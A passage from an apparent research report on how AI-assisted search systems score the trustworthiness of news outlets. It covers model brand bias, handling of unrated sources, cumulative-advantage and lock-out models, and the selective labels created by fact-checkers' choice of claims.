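The main model gave "Yes" a probability of over 99% with the *New York Times* name and about 1% with the *National Enquirer* name. With a generic name, the probability was about 68% in a broadsheet layout and 50% in a tabloid layout. The learned default for an unknown newspaper was therefore close to neutral, though the page design could change it.

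The researchers then varied the quality of the articles. One version of each article named its sources and cited public records, while the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational language. Changing the outlet's name had about 1.8 times as much effect as changing the quality of the sourcing. Under a respected name, the badly sourced articles still had an average score equivalent to an 83% chance of "Yes", which is higher than the score for a neutral article under a generic name.

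The model could detect the difference in sourcing. When the researchers asked it whether an article cited specific sources, its answers depended on the text and hardly at all on the outlet's name.

Larger models generally separated trusted from distrusted brands more sharply, although scores from different models are not strictly comparable. If this pattern continues, better models may put unknown outlets at a greater disadvantage against respected ones. Instructing the main model to weigh only the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the effect of the name by 89%. But such instructions may not always work. *Brand-as-Memory* also describes an experiment on twelve language models whose preferences for certain sources persisted despite explicit instructions to ignore them.

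### Withholding the name

Hiding the name removes the cue altogether. Eldifrawi and colleagues do this in their article-by-article method, which gives recent articles more weight.

The researchers checked whether the model could identify a source from its text. They gave Llama 3.3 an article from each of the 60 sites whose articles all postdated its release, and asked it to name the site. They ran the test three times with different articles, and the model never named the right site. For a salmon pasta recipe from diply.com, it guessed a cooking site.

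GPT-5.5, a newer model, rated the same sites from its own knowledge and matched Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings 56% of the time. The method with names withheld matched them 92% of the time, and random guessing would match 33%. The comparison somewhat favours the method with names withheld, because its decision tree had learned from 240 other sites how Media Bias/Fact Check assigns ratings, while GPT-5.5 had no such examples.

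All the analysed errors occurred on sites with fewer than eight articles, where a single article can decide the rating. The collection contained one Fox News article, which was accurate and neutral, so the method rated the whole site high, although Media Bias/Fact Check rates it low. Another site had one article from 2025 and four from 2016. The recent article carried 71% of the weight, so one mistake about it changed the site's rating. A system should therefore wait until a new outlet has published at least eight articles before rating it.

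Even when a source's name is removed, a model still has its assumptions about style. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models the front-page text of 2,302 news sites and asked whether each site was reliable, without defining "reliable". The models identified between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. But GPT-4o mini also classed 33% of the reliable sites as unreliable.

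The keywords the models gave to explain their decisions included "neutral tone" and "local news" for reliable sites, and "sensationalism" and "deep state" for unreliable ones. These explanations may not reflect what produced the answers, but they suggest that the models had learned what reliable journalism usually sounds like. This would help the new outlet, which covers local affairs in plain language, but also a content farm that imitates a local paper. All three models were more likely to misclassify a reliable site if it leaned right, so an honest conservative newcomer might have a harder start.

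Another weakness in the results from Eldifrawi and colleagues is that all the labels come from Media Bias/Fact Check. The 92% measures agreement with one organisation, whose judgments may be wrong or reflect a particular editorial view. Loru and colleagues note that the organisation's credibility ratings also depend on a site's traffic and longevity. A new site could therefore receive a lower label partly for being new, and a method that learned to reproduce the labels would repeat the penalty. Eldifrawi and colleagues defend their choice by citing a correlation of 0.81 between these ratings and NewsGuard's.

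### When the unknown source is the only one

A model may rank an unknown source last and still repeat everything it publishes. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) tests the media literacy of language models. It uses generated documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters, written in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction. The least trustworthy category, "Unknown", contained rambling, conspiratorial documents with no named source.

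In one task, the only relevant document was unreliable. The researchers told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources and answer "I don't know" if they had no better source. In another task, an encyclopedia article contradicted the unreliable document, and the models had to give the encyclopedia's answer. The table shows how often the models failed when the unreliable document came from the "Unknown" category.

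| Model | Failed when the unknown source was alone | Failed when an encyclopedia contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 2.7% |
| o4-mini | 99.7% | 2.7% |
| o3 | 100% | 1.8% |

OpenAI's o3 nearly always rejected the unknown document when it had an alternative, but never when it had none. Its low trust affected how it ranked sources but didn't stop it from using the lowest-ranked one. Newer models may do better, but o3, already a strong reasoning model, did no better than GPT-4o on this task.

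Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that the problem begins in training. Developers usually train models on text without labels identifying its source, so a model has to learn about sources mostly from their style. When asked, the models could identify which sources were better, but they often failed to apply that judgment. In a test with real news articles, Gemini 2.5 Pro described Reuters as more trustworthy than an unknown source but still declined to choose between their conflicting claims.

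The "Unknown" documents were both unattributed and wildly written, so the test can't show how a model would treat a sober article from an unfamiliar newspaper. But if a model repeats even conspiratorial text when it has no other source, it would probably repeat the new outlet's report of a council vote. That helps readers when the outlet is honest, but it also means a fabricator can get its claims into answers by choosing subjects that nobody else covers.

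### When a model declines to rate a source

Declining to rate an unfamiliar site is more honest than inventing facts about it, but a system that chooses which pages to cite must still decide how to treat a site with no rating.

Suppose a search finds five relevant pages and the system will cite three. The model rates four of the sites 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and returns −1 for the new outlet. Whether the new outlet is cited depends on how the software handles the −1.

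| Treatment of the refusal | New outlet's position | Cited? |
|---|---|---|
| Sort −1 like any other score | Fifth | No |
| Leave out unrated sites | None | No |
| Replace it with a cautious 0.30 | Fourth | No |
| Replace it with the average of the other four, 0.55 | Third | Yes |

The first treatment puts the outlet below a site that the model rated poor, although −1 was meant to indicate only that the model had no information. A programmer could cause this accidentally by sorting the ratings. Each of the other treatments is also a default prior, even if the programmer never thought of it as one.

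In Yang and Menczer's study, only 41% of the sites had ratings from all nine models, so a designer who required a rating from every model would exclude the other 59%. Switching to a smaller model would supply many of the missing ratings, but some of them would describe the wrong organisation.

A model's refusal to score a site is more useful as a signal to collect evidence than as a low score. The system could record separately that the model has no information about the site, and have a model assess some of the site's articles with the name withheld. This takes more work than asking for a score, but the system needs to do it only for sites that come up in searches.

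The system may not have time for that before the user expects an answer. Yang and Menczer warn about data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable information, because the only sources available may be ones the model doesn't know. If only the new outlet reported a council decision, a system that left out unrated sites would give the reader nothing. It could instead name the outlet as its source and add that it found no other source to confirm the report.

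## How an early lead becomes permanent

When several outlets cover a subject, a system that gives a new outlet a lower trust score will also use it less, and so collect less evidence of its accuracy. The new outlet's score can then stay below those of older outlets even if its reporting is just as good. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, in which an early lead produces further gains beyond what quality explains.

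The sociologist Robert Merton made the idea famous in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), named after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have plenty. Nobel laureates had told Merton's colleague Harriet Zuckerman that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little, sometimes for comparable work.

In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Merton describes two papers that the geneticists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby wrote as equal partners and published side by side. The first, with Hubby's name first, had about 310 citations, and the second, with Lewontin's name first, had about 525. Lewontin was already well known to the population geneticists who read both papers, and the two men attributed the difference to the Matthew effect. But the first paper described a method and the second reported results, so readers may have had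 more use for the second.

The same doubt arises with news sites. An established outlet has earned its score of 0.90 if nine in ten of its claims are true. Its lead over the new outlet is unearned only because the two are equally accurate, and the system cannot detect that until it checks the new outlet's claims.

### Trust, exposure and scored claims

In this loop, the system gives trusted sources more exposure. More of their claims are then scored, because users report errors in what they see and checkers concentrate on what people read.

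As more of an accurate source's claims are scored, its score becomes higher and more certain. With a = b = 1 and nine in ten checks favourable, the new outlet's score rises from 0.83 after ten checks to 0.90 after 200, while its standard deviation falls from 0.10 to 0.02. A system that ranks sources by a cautious estimate, as Li and colleagues' confidence-aware method does, gives credit for the added certainty as well as the higher score.

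More checks lower an inaccurate source's score because they expose more errors. This makes a scoring system different from a popularity chart, where more exposure usually helps good and bad entries alike.

Online markets provide some evidence that being trusted helps a trader get rated. *Online Reputation Systems and Cumulative Advantage* (Jann and Wehrli, 2007) analyzes 177,561 DVD sales on eBay's German site. Traders gave positive ratings sooner to partners who already had better reputations. They left no rating in about 17% of cases and a negative one in fewer than 1%, so a trader's score depended largely on whether partners left a rating at all. However, reputable traders may also have given better service, which would earn them quicker praise.

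### The lock-out model

In a simple model, the loop can permanently exclude an accurate source. The system shows a source only while its score is at least 0.5, and it checks only the claims it shows. Each claim is correct with probability *p*.

Under the update rule, the score is at least 0.5 as long as a + s is at least b + f. Let d = a − b be the source's starting margin. The system then keeps showing the source while

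d + s − f ≥ 0

Each correct claim raises the margin by one, and each error lowers it by one. When the margin reaches −1, the system stops showing the source and so stops checking it, which means the score can't recover. This state is called lock-out.

To find the chance of lock-out, let *x* be the chance that the margin ever falls one step below its present value. With probability 1 − p, the next claim is wrong and the margin falls at once. With probability *p*, the next claim is correct and the margin rises, so it must then fall two steps, which has probability x². Therefore

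x = (1 − p) + p × x²

The solutions are 1 and (1 − p)/p. When *p* is above one half, the margin tends to rise, and the smaller solution applies. Lock-out requires the margin to fall d + 1 steps, so its probability is

((1 − p) / p)^(d + 1)

| Accuracy | d = 0, as in Beta(1, 1) | d = 1, as in Beta(2, 1) | d = 2, as in Beta(3, 1) | d = 6, as in Beta(8, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% | 1.2% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
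| 0.8 | 25% | 6.3% | 1.6% | 0.006% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 44% | 30% | 5.9% |

With no margin, the system permanently locks out a quarter of the sources that are right four times in five. Four-fifths of these lock-outs happen at the first checked claim, which a fifth of the sources get wrong.

Prior strength makes no difference here if the margin stays the same. Beta(10, 10) moves much more slowly than Beta(1, 1), but both start exactly at the threshold, so a single error puts either below it.

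A margin also protects bad sources. If *p* is below one half, the system eventually stops showing the source, but the average number of claims it shows first is

(d + 1) / (1 − 2p)

When *d* is 0, a source with an accuracy of 0.4 lasts for 5 claims on average, and readers see three false ones. When *d* is 2, it lasts for 15 claims on average, and readers see nine false ones. With Beta(8, 2), they see 21. The designer therefore has to weigh lost newcomers against errors shown to readers when choosing *d*.

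### Changing the assumptions

A threshold of 0.5 is lenient. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and a source starts exactly there, with Beta(3, 1). Each error now cancels three correct claims. For thresholds of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, a source that starts at the threshold *t* and has an accuracy above it escapes lock-out with probability

(p − t) / (p × (1 − t))

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 increases the chance of lock-out from 25% to 75% for a source with an accuracy of 0.8, and from 11% to 33% for the new outlet. Both sources are accurate enough to pass, but the higher threshold leaves them less room for bad luck.

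If a new source's default score is below the threshold, the system never shows the source, so lock-out is certain. This can easily happen in a system that shows only its few highest-scoring sources, because the lowest score among them becomes the threshold. Unknown sources were locked out this way in Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's test.

In the model, every verdict is correct and every error is separate. If checkers give the wrong verdict on one claim in ten, they will mark only 82% of the new outlet's claims as true, and its chance of lock-out with no margin doubles to 22%. Repeated errors are more damaging. If an outlet repeats each mistake in three articles and the checker counts all three, each mistake lowers the outlet's margin by three points. An outlet that gets four stories in five right then has the same 75% chance of lock-out as under the higher threshold.

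An outlet's accuracy can also change. It might make mistakes in its first month and then hire a good editor, but a system that has stopped checking it will not detect any improvement. Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor could help if it reduced the weight of old results over time. The score would move back towards its default, and if the default was above 0.5, the source would eventually reappear. With a = b, the score would approach 0.5 from below but never reach it.

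The most important assumption is that the system checks only the claims it shows. If it also checked others, lock-out would no longer be permanent. The new outlet, having just dropped out, would need only 1.25 further checks on average to return. The next section covers how trust affects which claims the system checks.

### The hot stove effect

Lock-out is an extreme case of the hot stove effect, which Denrell and March (2001) analysed in people and organisations in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never again sit on any stove lid, hot or cold.

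A cat that burns itself on one stove and then avoids all stoves never learns that most are cold. Similarly, if a careful outlet gets its first claim wrong, the system stops showing the outlet's work, so nobody checks its later claims and its score stays low. Overestimates are more likely to be corrected, because the system keeps showing work from sources with high scores. When a fabricator gets its first five claims right by luck, checkers go on to examine more of them, and its score falls.

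As a result, scores can be too low on average even when every check is fair. If a large group of sources with an accuracy of 0.8 starts from Beta(1, 1) in the lock-out model, three-quarters eventually reach scores close to 0.8. The rest are locked out with scores below 0.5, most of them at 0.33, so the average for the whole group is about 0.69.

Many systems show a poorly rated source less often instead of excluding it. Denrell proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the negative bias remains even then. Suppose a checker examines one claim from each of many sources, all with an accuracy of 0.8. If the claim is correct, the checker examines nine more from that source, and if it is wrong, only one more. The average share of correct claims will be 0.82 for sources that start well and 0.40 for those that start badly. Four-fifths of the sources start well, so the overall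 average is 0.74, below their true accuracy of 0.8.

Examining the same number of claims in both cases would remove this bias. A carefully chosen prior doesn't remove it entirely, because Denrell also shows that most learners who update by Bayes' rule end up underestimating an option.

### How equal sources drift apart

Exposure can become very unequal even if no source makes an early error. The standard illustration is the Pólya urn, which *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt, 2025) uses to show how luck can look like quality. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats the process.

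Let each new black ball stand for a time the system cites outlet A, and each new red ball for a time it cites outlet B. The chance that it cites A next is

(1 + citations of A) / (2 + all citations)

This is the update rule with a = b = 1, except that it counts citations instead of correct claims. The outlets start out identical, and nothing in the process measures their accuracy.

A's share of the citations eventually settles, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. There is a 50% chance that one outlet ends up with at least three times as many citations as the other, and a 20% chance of at least nine times as many. The outlet the system cites first has a 75% chance of finishing ahead. If the urn had started with 100 balls of each colour, A's share would end between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time.

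Gelastopoulos and colleagues then consider a process with no feedback. It picks a number between 0 and 1 at random and uses it as the chance of black in every draw. The two processes produce every sequence of colours with the same probability, so no statistical test can tell them apart. An engineer who saw only the citation counts couldn't tell whether A was ahead because it was better or because it was lucky.

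The result applies well beyond urns. A well-known model explains scientists' citation records by giving each scientist a fixed level of ability. Gelastopoulos and colleagues built a model in which all scientists start equal and each success makes further success more likely. It fitted the records of 2,908 scientists as well as the fixed-ability model did.

Independent fact-checks would give the engineer the missing information, because they measure accuracy directly. But truth-discovery programs get their verdicts from votes weighted by trust, so those verdicts also depend on the early lead.

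### Eight histories of the same songs

Events on the real web happen only once, so nobody can see which outlets would have become famous with different luck. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) solved this problem for music by running several histories side by side.

Researchers built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 participants, mostly from a site for teenagers. Participants could listen to, rate and download the songs. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the others at random among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

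A song's popularity in the group without download counts served as a measure of its quality, because listeners there couldn't see what others had downloaded. In all eight worlds with download counts, popular songs were more popular and unpopular ones less popular than in that group. The same song could also do well in one world and badly in another.

The researchers first ran the experiment with the songs in a random grid. They then ran it again with the songs listed by popularity in the worlds that showed download counts, and success became more unequal and less predictable. This second version is closer to a search system, which also puts the highest-scoring results at the top.

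The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between. A news-scoring system that checks facts should do better, because a download doesn't show that a song is good the way a correct claim shows that an outlet was right.

In a later experiment, described in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the songs' true popularity ranking and showed the false ranking to 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run.

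### Giving strangers a head start

In *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, Van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014) ran experiments on four real websites to test whether early success leads to more success. They gave early success to randomly chosen people or projects, then counted the support that others gave afterwards. Because the recipients were chosen at random, quality could not explain any difference between the groups.

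| Website | What the researchers gave | Average later support without it | Average later support with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter, for funding projects | A donation to 100 of 200 new projects | 1.11 donations | 2.49 donations |
| Epinions, for product reviews | A "very helpful" rating to some of 305 new reviews | 11.4 positive ratings | 14.9 positive ratings |
| Change.org, for petitions | 12 signatures to 100 of 200 new petitions | 1.74 signatures | 2.32 signatures |

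On Kickstarter, 70% of the projects that received a donation attracted another donor, compared with 39% of the rest. The fourth website was Wikipedia, where the researchers gave awards to some of the most productive editors, who then received more awards from other users. *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production* describes an earlier trial with a similar result, in which twelve of the editors who were given an award at random later won others, compared with two in the control group.

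Healy (2014), in *Success breeds success up to a point*, points out that these sites are supposed to recognise quality by combining many people's judgments. A system that scores sources is supposed to do the same, so designing it to recognise quality doesn't protect it from early luck.

The researchers also tested whether a bigger start led to proportionally more success. They gave some Kickstarter projects no donation, some one donation worth 1% of the goal, and some four such donations from separate donors. Of these groups, 32%, 74% and 87% of projects, respectively, attracted further support. The first donation raised the share by 42 percentage points. The next three together raised it by only 13 points, an increase that was not statistically significant.

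Soong Moon Kang, one of the researchers, said in *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014) that help has much more effect on those who start with very little. Similarly, under the update rule, each correct claim in a row raises a score by less than the one before. If the pattern holds for news sites, a new outlet needs a little early recognition much more than it needs to match the established outlet's record.

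The result for petitions was weak enough that it could have been chance, so van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, repeated that part with more control. They wrote 400 petitions about economic inequality and started each one with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures. Excluding people who signed several of the petitions, those that started with 5 signatures gained an average of 0.47, and those that started with 59 gained 0.81. The effect was real but tiny, at about one extra signature for every 150 the researchers supplied.

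This experiment tested only whether people are more willing to sign when they see that others have signed. The researchers kept the number of signatures too low for any petition to reach the site's home page or its list of popular petitions, so early success could not bring more exposure. In a source-scoring system, exposure matters more, and an early lead could have a considerably larger effect.

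### Skill, luck and academic stars

Large differences in attention can also arise without any feedback. *Academic superstars* (Heesen 2016) models scientists who have limited time and prefer to read the papers with the most evidence. Each paper reports some number of repetitions of each experiment. Suppose there are two experiments, and every combination of repetition numbers appears in some paper. Then each additional repetition of both experiments at least doubles a paper's average readership, so a paper with five repetitions of each has on average at least 16 times as many readers as a paper with one of each.

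A search system that always uses the highest-scoring sources has the same tendency. It may use an outlet that scores 0.91 in nearly every answer and one that scores 0.89 in hardly any, although a couple of checks could reverse their order.

The usefulness of this concentration depends on whether the stars are skilled or lucky. Heesen defines skilled stars as those whose past work predicts good future work, and proves that if good scientists are rare enough, most stars will be lucky. The same reasoning applies to perfect records. Suppose 5% of sources have an accuracy of 0.95 and the rest have an accuracy of 0.80. Among sources that get their first five claims right, only 11% belong to the more accurate group. Among those that get their first 20 right, 62% do, and among those that get their first 50 right, over 99% do.

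Heesen argues that nobody can separate the lucky stars from the skilled ones, since their past records look the same. But a scoring system can do so if it keeps checking their claims until the lucky ones make mistakes. Checking only the stars would still miss skilled sources that had bad luck at the start.

The advantage of early success also creates an incentive to cheat. In *Cumulative Advantage and the Incentive to Commit Fraud in Science*, Heesen shows that questionable research practices can benefit a scientist over a career even when they don't for any single publication, because early status makes later status easier to get. Similarly, a publisher who knows that the first few checks matter most could publish safe, trivial facts at first and fabricate later.

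### When being rare helps

Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019) show in *The Few-get-richer* that when sources are ranked by popularity, a small group can attract more visitors in total than a large group would in the same position.

The explanation depends on users having different tastes. If three left-leaning sites compete with 17 right-leaning ones, readers who want left-leaning news concentrate their clicks on the three sites. Those sites rise in the ranking and then attract readers who have no preference and click near the top. Readers who want right-leaning news spread their clicks over 17 sites, so each one rises more slowly.

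The researchers tested the idea with pictures of cats and dogs. They assigned 786 participants to eight groups of about 100, and each participant chose one picture from a list of 20. The list started with the dogs at the bottom. The order stayed fixed in half of the groups, and in the others the pictures with the most clicks moved to the top.

| Dog pictures among the 20 | Share of clicks on dogs, fixed order | Share of clicks on dogs, order by popularity |
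|---|---|---|
| 17 | 44% | 53% |
| 12 | 37% | 69% |
| 8 | 40% | 76% |
| 3 | 27% | 71% |

When the order followed popularity, three dogs received a larger share of the clicks than 17 did. Eight dogs received an even larger share, but the participants in that group happened to include more dog lovers. Dog lovers also outnumbered cat lovers overall, 55% to 30%, which helped the dogs. But in simulations, the advantage of having fewer items persisted even when seven times as many users preferred the larger group of items.

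If the new outlet is one of very few in its language, readers who want news in that language will look for it, and their clicks could move it above better-known rivals.

Readers have to be able to find it, though. In the experiment, a participant could scroll down to the last picture, but a system that writes its answer from four sources gives readers no list to scroll through. The ranking must also respond to clicks, which is risky because clicks measure demand and not accuracy. Germano and colleagues warn that the same process can lift a few fake news sites to the top. If a determined audience wants these sites, banning only some of them could increase total traffic to the rest.

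### Does the loop correct itself?

A defender of track-record scoring can reply that early luck fades because every check moves a score towards the source's true accuracy, so good sources should rise and bad ones should fall. Merton also expected opposing processes to eventually slow the widening of gaps.

The reply is largely right about overrated sources, as long as the checks are independent, because a system that relies heavily on a source gives people many chances to find the source's mistakes. It also holds for most accurate newcomers in the lock-out model, where 89% of sources as good as the new outlet are never shut out, even with no margin.

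An accurate source that has already fallen behind has a harder time recovering. According to *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes* (2019), a ranking by popularity settles in the long run, but often more than one final order is possible. Lower-quality links can then stay on top permanently, especially if users give high positions much more attention. The analysis also covers rankings that combine popularity with other features.

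For example, suppose that two links would receive 60% and 40% of the clicks if they were equally visible, and that the top position doubles a link's chance of a click. If the worse link starts at the top, it gets 80 clicks (2 × 40) for every 60 that the better link gets, so it stays there. If the top position increased clicks by only 30%, the worse link would get 52 for every 60, and the better link would overtake it. The better link can recover only if its advantage in quality is larger than its rival's advantage in position.

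Scores based on independent checks avoid this trap as long as some of the checks cover sources the system doesn't show, but recovery can still be slow. Suppose the system checks one claim a week from each source it shows and one every 100 weeks from each source it doesn't. The new outlet, having just fallen below the threshold, needs an average of 1.25 checks to rise back above it, which would take 125 weeks, or about two years and five months.

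An outlet that depends on readers for its income may not last that long. The review *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that scientists just above the cut-off in a grant competition later accumulated more than twice as much funding as those just below it, partly because the unsuccessful scientists stopped applying.

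## When trust decides which claims get checked

In the lock-out model, a system checks only the claims it shows. Real checkers look more widely, but they prefer claims that many people have seen, that come from someone important, or that look wrong. An outlet's record therefore depends both on how often it is right and on how checkers choose which of its claims to check.

Data has selective labels when an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gives the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant will miss a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. Judges try to release people who will come back, so the released defendants are not a random sample, and their behaviour is a poor guide to what the others would have done. With news sources, the outcome is a verdict of true or false, which is known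 only if a checker decides to examine the claim.

A system can often get a missing verdict on a news claim later by paying for a check, because the claim is true or false whether or not anybody checks it. A jailed defendant, by contrast, has no chance to miss the hearing, so that outcome never exists. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes these two cases. Even for news claims, the evidence may disappear before anybody checks it. In August 2026, Wack and Warren looked up 39,186 posts that users of the social network X had questioned in January and February, and found that 11.5% had disappeared (*Fact-check?*, 2026).

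### Why more checks don't help

Suppose an outlet publishes 1,000 claims. Of these, 100 are contentious, such as accusations of corruption, and 30% of them are false. The other 900 are routine, such as dates and match results, and 2% of them are false. Checkers find contentious claims more interesting, so they examine 50 of the 100 contentious claims but only 50 of the 900 routine ones.

| Kind of claim | Published | False | Checked | Found false, on average |
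|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contentious | 100 | 30 | 50 | 15 |
| Routine | 900 | 18 | 50 | 1 |
| All | 1,000 | 48 (4.8%) | 100 | 16 (16%) |

The checkers make no mistakes, but the outlet's measured error rate is more than three times its true rate. This is because half of the claims they check are contentious, compared with a tenth of those the outlet publishes.

Unlike the error from selective checking, the error from a short record shrinks as checks accumulate. If checkers picked this outlet's claims at random, the score might be well off after ten checks, but it would approach the true accuracy of 0.952 with more. If they keep dividing their checks equally between the two kinds of claim, the score approaches 0.84 instead. After 10,000 such checks, its standard deviation would be only 0.004, so the score would look precise but be about 0.11 too low.

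### Weighting the checks

The cure is to count each checked claim in proportion to how many published claims it represents. Checkers examined half of the contentious claims, so each one represents two. They examined one in 18 routine claims, so each of those represents 18. The estimated number of false claims is then

15 × 2 + 1 × 18 = 48

out of 50 × 2 + 50 × 18 = 1,000, which gives the correct 4.8%. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, because each claim's weight is 1 divided by its chance of selection.

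The method fails if checkers never examine routine claims. Those claims then have zero chance of selection, so their weight, 1 divided by that chance, is undefined. Checkers can't tell from the contentious claims how often the outlet gets a match result wrong, so no choice of weights can recover the overall rate.

It also fails if the checkers chose claims based on something outside the database. Suppose they can partly guess which claims are wrong, so that a false contentious claim is twice as likely to be checked as a true one. About 23 of their 50 contentious checks would then find an error, instead of 15, and the weighted estimate would rise to 6.4%. The system could correct for this only if it had a measure of how well the checkers guess.

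Even when both conditions hold, the estimate can be imprecise, because each error found in the 50 routine checks raises it by 1.8 percentage points. There is a 35% chance that these checks find no errors, which makes the estimate about 3%, and a 26% chance that they find two or more, which makes it about 6.6% or higher.

### The same fault in medical testing

Medical researchers know this problem as verification bias. Doctors usually order an expensive or painful confirming test, such as a biopsy, only when a cheaper test suggests disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of predicting heart conditions from electrical recordings, connects modern work on selective labels to Begg and Greenes's 1983 paper on this bias.

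Cronin and Vickers (2008) work through an example with 500 patients in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. A scan looks abnormal in 100 patients, and biopsies of 75 of them find cancer in 50. The scan looks normal in the other 400, and biopsies of 40 of them find cancer in 5.

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers (91%) and cleared 35 of 60 healthy people (58%). But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so each of the five missed cancers represents ten. Weighting by the method of Begg and Greenes reverses the pattern, with an estimated 57% of cancers caught and 91% of healthy people cleared.

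The corrected figure depends heavily on those few missed cancers. The scan would appear to catch 77% of cancers if the 40 biopsies had found two, and 87% if they had found one. Cronin and Vickers simulated a study of 5,000 patients in which a tenth had the confirming test. They found that the corrected accuracy was about right on average but as imprecise as in a fully checked study of 100 patients. A scoring system that rarely checks routine claims is likely to produce similarly imprecise estimates.

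### Which way the error runs

The way checkers choose claims can hurt an unknown source in two ways. If they examine only prominent sources, the unknown one has no record and keeps its default score. If they examine unknown sources only when something looks suspicious, the source gets a worse record than it deserves.

To see the size of the second effect, suppose the established outlet and the new one both publish the mix of claims in the table above. Checkers follow the established outlet every day and sample its claims at random. They check the new outlet only when somebody complains about a contentious story, and false stories are no more likely than true ones to draw complaints. After 20 checks of each, they will have found about one error at the established outlet and six at the new one. With a = b = 1, the scores are 0.91 and 0.68, although the outlets are equally accurate. If the low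 score makes checkers more suspicious, they will keep choosing contentious claims, and the new outlet's score will settle near 0.70.

A bad source can also avoid a low trust score if nobody checks its claims. Loth and colleagues searched Google's database of published fact-checks for the 2,672 problem sites in CRED-1 and found fact-checks for only 67. Those 67 sites had 332 checked claims in total, 115 of them from just five sites. A system that took its track records from this database would leave the other 2,605 sites at their default score, although raters had already listed them as problem sites.

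The CRED-1 score counts each fact-check against a site, whatever the verdict. The part of the score based on fact-checks falls from 0.82 for a site with one check to about zero for a site with 50. This is a tolerable shortcut for a list made up almost entirely of problem sites, but if it were applied to all news sites, it would penalise a source for attracting attention.

### How fact-checkers choose

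Fact-checkers can examine only a tiny share of what people publish. *Spotting the harmful needles in the haystack* (Cunliffe-Jones and Dudfield, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the British charity Full Fact used AI tools to count an average of 240,437 items a day that it or other users of its tools could check. Software removes more than 99% of these items, including opinions, predictions and repeated claims. Full Fact writes at most ten full checks a day, or about one for every 24,000 items counted.

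Cunliffe-Jones and Dudfield also asked 70 leading organisations how they choose which claims to check. Potential harm was a factor for 93% of them, audience size for 83%, the speaker's influence for 81% and requests from readers for 47%. Full Fact (2025) says it is more likely to check a claim made by the Prime Minister on national radio than one made by a councillor on local radio.

For some checkers, a large audience is close to a requirement. Cazzamatta (2025), in *The truth game*, interviewed 40 fact-checkers and analysed 3,154 of their articles from eight countries. Wack and Warren report the study's prerequisites for selection as a checkable claim, available evidence and resources, and wide spread. A claim that few people have seen then has almost no chance of being selected, and weighting cannot fix that gap.

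Many fact-checks, such as those of anonymous Facebook posts, do not concern news outlets and so add nothing to any outlet's track record. *Fact-Checkers as New Journalistic Mediators* (Cazzamatta, 2025) reports that online rumours made up 90% to 100% of the output of news agencies' fact-checking units, except at the German agency dpa.

*Fact checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) sets out criteria for choosing which claims to check: whether a claim would give people a substantially false understanding, whether enough people believe it to cause harm, and whether they are able and motivated to act on it. These priorities make sense for people trying to prevent harm, because a false rumour about a vaccine deserves attention before a wrong date in a village paper. But a designer who wants to know how often the village paper is right also needs checks of ordinary claims, and choosing claims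 by potential harm will produce very few of those.

Fact-checkers also select which investigations to publish. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), a study of Full Fact's published fact-checks about AI-generated content, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues explain that checkers often drop an investigation that is inconclusive or finds no misinformation. They therefore warn readers against generalising from published checks.

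### Where the true verdicts go

Wack and Warren found that the published record is lopsided. In a collection of about 118,000 claims checked by 39 English-language organisations between 1995 and 2025, only 8% of the verdicts were "true". Among the organisations with at least 500 checks, the median share of "true" verdicts was 1.1%.

If a system used these verdicts as its scored claims, any source that attracted checkers would get a low score. Suppose a source has ten verdicts, one of them "true", and the system counts the other nine as errors. With a = b = 1, its score is 2/12, or 0.17, while a source that nobody has checked has 0.50. The established outlet's record of 180 correct claims out of 200 could hardly come from published fact-checks alone. Someone would have to check its ordinary reporting as well.

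Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a plain yes or no, was very different from the other organisations in the collection, with 73.7% of its verdicts "true". Wack and Warren also studied 19,042 posts that users asked Grok, the AI assistant on X, to check and that it judged true or false. Grok judged 51.4% of them true. The share of true verdicts can therefore vary widely, but the choice of claims may not explain all of the difference, because the topics and the checkers differ too.

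Readers' questions are not a random sample either, since people ask about posts they have seen and doubted. Grok's verdicts are also an imperfect standard. Wack and Warren cite a test on 188 posts in which an earlier version of Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time. The professionals agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time, so some of the noise in any track record comes from the checkers.

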